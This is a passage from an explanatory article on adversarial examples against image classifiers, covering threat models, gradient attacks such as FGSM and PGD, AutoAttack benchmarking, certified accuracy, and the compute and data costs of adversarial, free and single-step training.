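# Low-cost and certified defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers

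## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. The alteration is often too faint to notice. *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models* (Ghiasi, 2022) lists face detection, self-driving cars, fraud detection and copyright systems among the applications where such images can cause serious problems.

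Researchers use two main kinds of defence. Adversarial training, the standard one, feeds the network newly altered images while it learns. It requires a lot of computation and many training examples, so much of Ghiasi's thesis is about finding less demanding substitutes. Certified defences compute a guarantee that no alteration below a stated size can change the label. Researchers report the success of both kinds as a percentage, which means little without knowing what the attacker was allowed to do and how hard anyone tried to break the defence.

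### The classifier and the threat model

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network takes this list, x, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which increases as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

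A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The first two parts define a set of permitted images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as every image z with valid pixel values whose distance from the original is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the distance is nearly always one of two norms of the change δ = z − x:

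- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image by up to 8 levels each on the 0–255 scale. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it on one colour value, which then moves by half its range, or spread it evenly, which moves each value by only about 2.3 levels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A robust accuracy of 60% under one norm is therefore not directly comparable to 60% under the other.

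These norms only roughly measure whether a person would see the same thing in the original and altered pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes its budgets from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every permitted change. It describes robustness to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could rotate the picture or shift its colours, which would exceed the budget without fooling a person. A budget that is too large is also useless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out, in response to an earlier robustness claim, that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey.

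A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send images to the network and read its outputs, or craft images on another network and hope that they transfer to the target. Most published robustness figures assume a white-box attacker.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas earlier explanations attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their argument requires only a weighted sum.

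A linear classifier can decide between two classes by the sign of a score, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value. Adding a change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. To raise the score as much as possible under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker changes every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε·sign(w). Each value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

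If a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, its absolute weights sum to 30.72. A perturbation with ε = 8/255 can then shift the score by 0.0314 × 30.72, or about 0.96, of which each input contributes only about 0.0003. This is enough to misclassify an image that had a score of 0.9 on the correct side, though no colour value changes by more than 8 levels. With weights of the same size, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

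Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in this example is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the worst case. This is why a classifier can do well on grainy photographs and still fail completely against an attacker, and why training on noise is a poor defence. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate on adversarial examples of 89.4% for an undefended network and 86.2% for one trained with random ±ε noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

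The argument is a proof for linear models but a disputed hypothesis for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image, and found significantly more nonlinearity along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This result counts against the explanation as first stated, although the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it still works.

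### Attacks by gradient, and training against them

In a deep network no single weight vector exists to read the signs from, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the image plays the same part. It tells the attacker, for each colour value, which direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The cost is one forward and one backward pass through the network. The step is exactly optimal for a two-class linear model. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can overshoot or head in a direction that stops paying off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

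xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π projects the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted set. For the ℓ∞ norm, this only requires clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula, which remains the objective of adversarial training:

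minimise over θ: 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case changes, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch.

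If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. PGD gives only a lower estimate of that maximum, and the evidence that the estimate is close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

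Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against 7-step PGD at ε = 8/255, shows how much one model's measured accuracy depends on the threat model. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under white-box attack, accuracy fell to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7-step PGD and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. When the 7-step attacker instead crafted the images on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, or 86.0% if the copy was trained only on natural images. A careless or dishonest report could quote any of these five attack figures as "accuracy under attack".

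### AutoAttack, the common yardstick

PGD results also depend on the attack's settings, especially the step size and the loss, and poor choices make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose these settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any one succeeds. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores. The third is FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth is Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack became the standard test because it needs no tuning and because it showed that many published robustness figures were too high. On 49 deterministic models from recent papers, it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but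 one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them.

Croce and colleagues then made AutoAttack the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, where an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In April 2026, the leaderboard's top entry for the same dataset and budget scored 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. Recent papers still report results from all or part of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs three of the attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computation, and estimates that this overstates robust accuracy by roughly half a percentage point.

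*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair objection to the budget if the system screens images with a detector. It is no reason to trust the labels of a classifier without a detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too.

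### Three accuracies and two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack within a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and has a certificate for, meaning a computed guarantee that the label is the same for every input within a stated distance of the image. Certified accuracy requires a correct label as well as a certificate because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything would earn a certificate on every image, yet on ten equally common classes it would be right 10% of the time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use much the same example to stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label and doesn't show whether the present label is right.

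Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust CIFAR-10 models compared at 8/255 reach 82–94% on unaltered images, while the reference for the best ordinary models is 99.44%. Differences in architecture explain part of that gap, but a substantial gap remained between models with the same architecture.

Behind robust and certified accuracy is a quantity that neither measures exactly: the share of test images on which no permitted change whatever causes an error. Computing it is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that for these norms it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack approaches it from above. When the attack succeeds on an image, that image is certainly not robust. When it fails, a better attack might still succeed, so the surviving share is an upper bound. A certificate approaches from below. Where the computation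 succeeds, the image is safe within the stated distance, and where it fails, the image may be safe anyway, because the methods (a later section explains them) rely on cautious approximations. For one classifier, one norm and one budget:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Either bound can be very loose. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under their automatic PGD with the cross-entropy loss, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The network's scores were so large that the probability of the correct label rounded to 1 and the computed gradient rounded to zero. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the attack can't use the gradient to find them. Accuracy fell to 41.16% with the loss that ignores the scale of the scores, and to 40.22% under the full ensemble of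 attacks.

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. The second entry on the RobustBench list adds a processing step called MeanSparse to the leading model. AutoAttack gave it 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack that replaces the added step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, which eliminated the apparent gain over the original model. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from the leaderboard for the same reason: randomised classifiers, those with zero gradients and those that run an optimisation loop at test time. Standard attacks can fail on these classifiers even when they are not robust, so testing them requires attacks designed for the particular defence.

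The two bounds are sometimes close. One MNIST network, trained to be certifiable at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, has a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Its original evaluation by attack gave an upper bound of 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%, almost entirely through the gradient-free Square Attack. The true figure therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. MNIST is an easy dataset, however, and Croce and colleagues warn that the lower bound is often far below the true figure for networks that were not trained to be certifiable. Their leaderboard reports only upper bounds.

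## What adversarial training costs in computation and examples

Adversarial training multiplies the computation because the trainer has to attack the network before every update. A network also usually needs many more images to become robust than to become accurate. A defence that needs less computation or fewer images is worth having only if it loses little of the accuracy that full adversarial training reaches.

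### Passes, operations and hours

An ordinary training step runs a batch of images forward through the network, then works backward to find how the loss depends on each parameter. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass to find how the loss depends on each colour value. An attack of K steps followed by one parameter update therefore takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch, where ordinary training takes one. By this count, the 7-step training of Mądry and colleagues takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and the 10-step version now common on CIFAR-10 takes eleven times as much. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this count, while *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the final update and counts K-step training as K times slower.

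The measured slowdown is somewhat smaller than the rule predicts. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report that ordinary training took 780 minutes and 7-step training of the same kind of network took 5,418 minutes (nearly four days), which is 6.9 times as long rather than the predicted 8. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 7-step training took 6.4 times as long as ordinary training, and 2-step training took 2.5 times as long rather than the predicted 3.

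One reason is that some backward passes take more computation than others. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. An ordinary backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass, so a whole training step takes about as many as three forward passes. An attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not the parameters, which halves its backward pass and brings the step to the equivalent of two forward passes. Each update in plain K-step training therefore takes the equivalent of 2K + 3 forward passes, compared with 3 in ordinary training. With seven attack steps, that is about 5.7 times as much computation.

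Their own recipe uses ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the original and attacked images. The ten steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes. The attack needs one more pass for the predictions on the original image, and the final loss and update take the equivalent of six because they involve both images. The total of 27 is nine times the computation of ordinary training, whereas the K + 1 rule gives eleven times.

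The choice of unit can change which of two methods looks less demanding. A count of passes doesn't account for the size of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same number of FLOPs as an earlier record-holder on a network less than a third of its size, so they made over three times as many passes. FLOPs don't account for how fast a given machine can carry them out. The steps of an attack have to run one after another, since each starts from the image that the last one produced, and a graphics processor (GPU) working on small batches may sit partly idle. Wall-clock time includes all of this and is what the builder pays for, but it doesn't carry over to another machine. The safest comparison gives the time for both methods with the same network on the same hardware, along with the FLOPs.

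The multiplier matters most where ordinary training already takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Shafahi and colleagues cite two early projects that used 53 and 128 GPUs. These hardware demands prompted the "free" and single-step methods that the next section covers.

### Why robustness may need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without attacks, its test accuracy was about 87%, so it had learned to recognise the classes, but not robustly. They asked whether the training method or a shortage of data was to blame, and answered using a model simple enough for proofs.

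Each example in the model has a label y of +1 or −1 and a list x of d numbers. The list equals y times a fixed but unknown vector θ, plus Gaussian noise. θ has length √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), for a small constant c. When d is large, the noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine the evidence from all d entries.

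A single labelled example is then enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner takes w = y·x as its weights and classifies new examples by the sign of w·x. For a new positive example, the signal contributes θ·θ = d to this score, and the largest noise term is typically about σ²√d = c²d in size. If c is small, the signal outweighs the noise, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

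The worst-case ℓ∞ shift is, as before, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is roughly ε·σ·d. It exceeds the signal d once ε·σ is above about 1, and since σ grows with the dimension, this happens for any fixed ε when the dimension is high enough. Averaging over n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The classifier resists the attack when ε·σ/√n is well below 1, so n must be of the order of ε²σ², or a constant times ε²√d. The theorem has the same form, for ε up to 1/4. It leaves the constants unspecified, but the growth with √d is enough to compare image sizes. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so under this model it requires about seven times as many examples at the same ε.

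No other learning algorithm could do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, no better than always giving the same answer. When examples are few, the best available estimate of θ has only small entries. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract that estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. A learner that has seen only the training examples then cannot tell the two classes apart, even with more computation or a larger network.

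The proof assumes two classes, Gaussian noise that is independent and of equal variance in every entry and grows with dimension at a particular rate, a θ drawn at random, and an ℓ∞ attacker. Schmidt and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the kind of data, using a second model in which every entry is −1 or +1 and some are flipped at random. Ordinary learning is about as easy as before, and linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each entry to −1 or +1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and becomes robust after a single example. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

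The theorem therefore shows that robust accuracy can require far more training data than clean accuracy, but it doesn't give the size of the gap for photographs. In experiments that trained on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

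*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that extra training examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) considers only clean accuracy and describes cases where more data improves it, worsens it, or causes double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training does not make up for the missing images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the standard CIFAR-10 recipe and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass over the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They named this decline robust overfitting. On ImageNet,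 further training of a published model at a budget of 4/255 lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. Ordinary networks rarely decline like this, so trainers usually run them for as long as they can.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them after each epoch and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a smaller network, this version reached 53.1% on the test set, close to the best result at any epoch, 53.3%. Early stopping also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. The published figure for TRADES, then a leading method, was 56.6%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and test attack reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point, though they chose that point using the test set. TRADES itself fell to 49.4% when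 they ran it to the end. A new defence that stops early may therefore outperform a fully trained baseline only because it stopped early.

In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, weight penalties and standard data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterwards. The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was a large set of extra unlabelled images, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large enough networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is suitable. They prove this by constructing such networks, but they do not show that ordinary training will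 find them.

### Images without labels

Unlabelled images can help because robustness depends partly on the classifier giving consistent answers. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into how often the classifier is wrong on unaltered images and how often an attack can change its answer. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so a trainer can reduce it with any relevant images, labelled or not.

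*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called robust self-training. The method trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, then runs adversarial training on both sets together. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a version of this method achieves robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires. Unlabelled examples make up the rest, although the total number of examples needed is larger by a constant factor.

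On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images don't replace the attack steps. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and gained 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 labelled images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of extra labelled images would have given.

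These experiments had unusually suitable data. Carmon and colleagues took their extra pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset, and used a classifier to pick out the relevant ones. In their Gaussian analysis, if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. Someone building a classifier for specialised images, such as medical scans, may have no such collection.

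### Generated images

Someone without a pool of unlabelled images can generate one with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures through many small corrections. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They specified the class of each image to be generated, so every image came with a label. With 50 million generated images and a large network, they reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy without outside data was 66.11%, which was achieved with 100 million images from an older diffusion model.

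One experiment useful for small budgets kept training computation fixed and varied only the number of generated images in the pool. Every run processed the same number of images per epoch for 400 epochs, so a larger pool required no extra passes through the classifier. Without generated images, AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 54.37% and fell to 45.29% by the end of training, a decline known as robust overfitting. With 100,000 generated images, it peaked at 58.85% and ended at 53.42%. With 500,000, the decline disappeared and accuracy ended at 62.77%, over eight points above the peak without generated images. Increasing the pool to 50 million added less than two points.

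Generating the images takes computation, though, and poor ones help less. Wang and colleagues measured quality by FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, where lower is better. Training with one million images made in 5 sampling steps, which had an FID of 35.5, gave 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps raised accuracy to 62.81% and twenty to 63.35%, and further steps did not help. Using ten steps instead of the usual twenty would therefore halve the sampling computation and lower robust accuracy by about half a point. Training the diffusion model also takes computation. A public model existed for CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues trained their own for CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

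The larger computational demand comes from training long enough to make full use of the generated images. With 20 million of them, robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. A matching run without generated images peaked at epoch 86, and further training did harm. Generated data therefore makes much longer training worthwhile, while removing the need for more labels. The best network took 2,000 epochs on eight A100 GPUs. Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

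### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how far larger networks and more generated images can raise robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million generated images, nearly all of which the network saw only once, and came in seven levels of quality. By their own cost formula, these runs range from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The whole project took over 10²². To the results they fitted curves such as

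L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack (mixed with the clean loss, as in TRADES), N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and in the full version B and E depend on image quality. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the training images are good. By that standard, Wang and colleagues trained too large a network on too little data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for their network of 267 million. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. The fit also predicts that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, which is a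 worthwhile trade for anyone who has to run the classifier on modest hardware.

The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, is the RobustBench leader from the previous section. The table compares it with CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 that used less compute. The first four rows use results from Wang and colleagues. Compute for these rows is calculated with Bartoldson and colleagues' formula (7,822 FLOPs per parameter per image processed) and excludes generating the images.

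| Training run | Training FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no generated images, stopped at epoch 91 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images, 400 epochs | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images, 2,000 epochs | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
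| WideResNet-82-8, same budget as the row above | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 500 million images | over 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first step up takes about four times as much computation and gains nine points. After that, each five- or sixfold increase in computation gains only two to four points. The second row is the sensible target for most small projects, and a low-computation defence that cannot match it has little to offer unless it needs even less computation or no generator.

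The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, close to a billion times the compute used in their best run. An extrapolation that long is at most a guess at the order of magnitude, and a better architecture or training method would change the curve. But the estimate is a strong reason not to expect scale alone to solve the problem.

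Three members of the research team also labelled all 2,629 images that fooled their best model. They got about 64% right on average, some 25 points worse than on the unaltered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. In 39% of these invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice.

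The match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck, since the sample was only three colleagues and the attack targeted the network, not the people. The invalid images matter more, because RobustBench sets its budgets on the assumption that no permitted change alters the true label, yet an attack at 8/255 seems to alter it for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If so, a score of 100% is neither possible nor desirable. Excluding the invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

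### The best results in 2025 and 2026

As of April 2026, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues was still at the top of the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, took 98 models for this setting from the leaderboard, all from 2018 to 2024. The steep rise of 2020 to 2024 has not continued on the leaderboard, though stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. Recent work looks for gains from sources other than size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses generated images and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements across settings and datasets.

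Robust accuracy on ImageNet is much lower, even at half the budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. Eleven models in its supplementary list range from 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of about 70% to 79%. The list leaves out the models in the study's main comparison, so 53.6% may not be the record. All eleven scored 2 to 6 points higher under PGD with 100 steps than under AutoAttack, so a builder who compared their own PGD result with the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures would probably overrate their model.

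Size explains little of the variation among these models. The best has 50 million parameters. Two models with about 104 million reach 49.6%, while a 29-million-parameter network from the same family as the best reaches 50.1%. That smaller network still required adversarial training at ImageNet scale, which a small project can avoid by starting from an existing robust model.

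## Training with fewer gradient computations

Attacking with fewer steps makes adversarial training faster. "Free" adversarial training gets its attack gradients from the backward passes already needed to update the network's weights. Single-step training replaces PGD with one FGSM step from a random starting point. These methods cut training on CIFAR-10 from days to hours or minutes. The main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness to PGD within about an epoch while its accuracy under the training attack rises sharply.

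### Free adversarial training

A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and collects the gradient for each parameter on the way. Continuing as far as the image takes little extra work. PGD training wastes this opportunity, because its attack steps use only the gradient for the image and its final update uses only the gradient for the parameters. Shafahi and colleagues, who include Ghiasi, use both gradients from every pass. In their algorithm, m is the number of passes on each batch and τ is the learning rate:

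1. Initialise the parameters θ and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take a batch of images.
3. Run the images plus δ forward and backward once. Keep the gradient for the parameters, g_θ, and the gradient for the images, g_x.
4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − τ·g_θ.
5. Update the perturbation: δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(g_x), −ε, ε).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the batch has had m passes. Then return to step 2 with a new batch, keeping δ as it is.

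Each batch has to be repeated because one pass gives only one attack step. By the eighth pass, seven steps have fitted the perturbation to these images, though the network has changed slightly after each one. Every step has the full size ε, whereas PGD usually takes smaller steps. Since δ starts at zero, each of its entries is always −ε, 0 or +ε. A new batch starts with a perturbation fitted to different images, so its starting point is more or less arbitrary.

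Running eight passes on every batch for 200 epochs would take 1,600 passes over the data, the same as 7-step PGD. Shafahi and colleagues therefore divide the number of epochs by m, the number of passes on each batch. With m = 8, the trainer goes through the dataset 25 times, which gives 200 passes and as many parameter updates as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

The drawback is that training returns to each image less often and makes several updates in a row on one small batch, so the network might forget what it learned from earlier batches. To measure this effect alone, Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, with no attack. Clean accuracy fell a little for small m and steeply for large m, but even at m = 16 it was higher than that of networks trained with 7-step PGD.

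Their main results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same WideResNet throughout. "Robust" means accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.20% | 816 | 69.20% | 14.86% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.35% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.15% | 767 |
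| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.79% | 785 | 59.27% | 24.88% | 776 |
| 2-step PGD | – | – | – | 67.94% | 16.50% | 2,053 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

Free training with m = 8 gives higher robust accuracy than 7-step PGD training on both datasets, in about a seventh of the time. Over five CIFAR-10 runs, its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with 20 restarts varied by only about 0.2 points. But the PGD baseline was weaker than it needed to be, possibly because of robust overfitting during its long run, and free training doesn't match well-tuned PGD training. *Fast is better than free* later trained a smaller network with 7-step PGD for only 40 epochs and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, compared with 46.18% for free training of the same network.

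On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, m = 4 gave the highest accuracy under 100-step PGD, at 43.4%, with 64.4% clean accuracy. With m = 2, the figures were 36.3% under attack and 71.2% clean. Values above 4 lowered both accuracies, and m = 8 gave 40.0% under attack and 58.1% clean. An ordinary network had 76.0% clean accuracy and almost none under attack. Each free training run took less than 50 hours on four P100 GPUs.

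At 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with 2-step PGD on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. Free training took 3,016 minutes and reached 60.2% accuracy on clean images and 31.8% under attack. The 2-step version took 10,435 minutes, 3.46 times as long, and reached 64.1% and 36.3%. That is a gain of about four points on both measures, though they describe it as only slightly better. Free training of the much deeper ResNet-152 roughly matched the 2-step results, with 64.4% and 36.0%. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of ResNet-50, which is still less than the 2-step run, but the deeper network needs more computation to classify each image.

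### Single-step training from a random start

FGSM training needs two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the update. Researchers had long dismissed it because the resulting networks resisted FGSM but not PGD. *Fast is better than free* starts from the observation that free training also takes full-sized FGSM steps, yet produces robust networks. One difference is that free training rarely begins an attack at the unaltered image. The paper's method therefore adds a random start to FGSM:

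δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each colour value

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

The trainer then updates the parameters on x + δ. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained for 30 epochs on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

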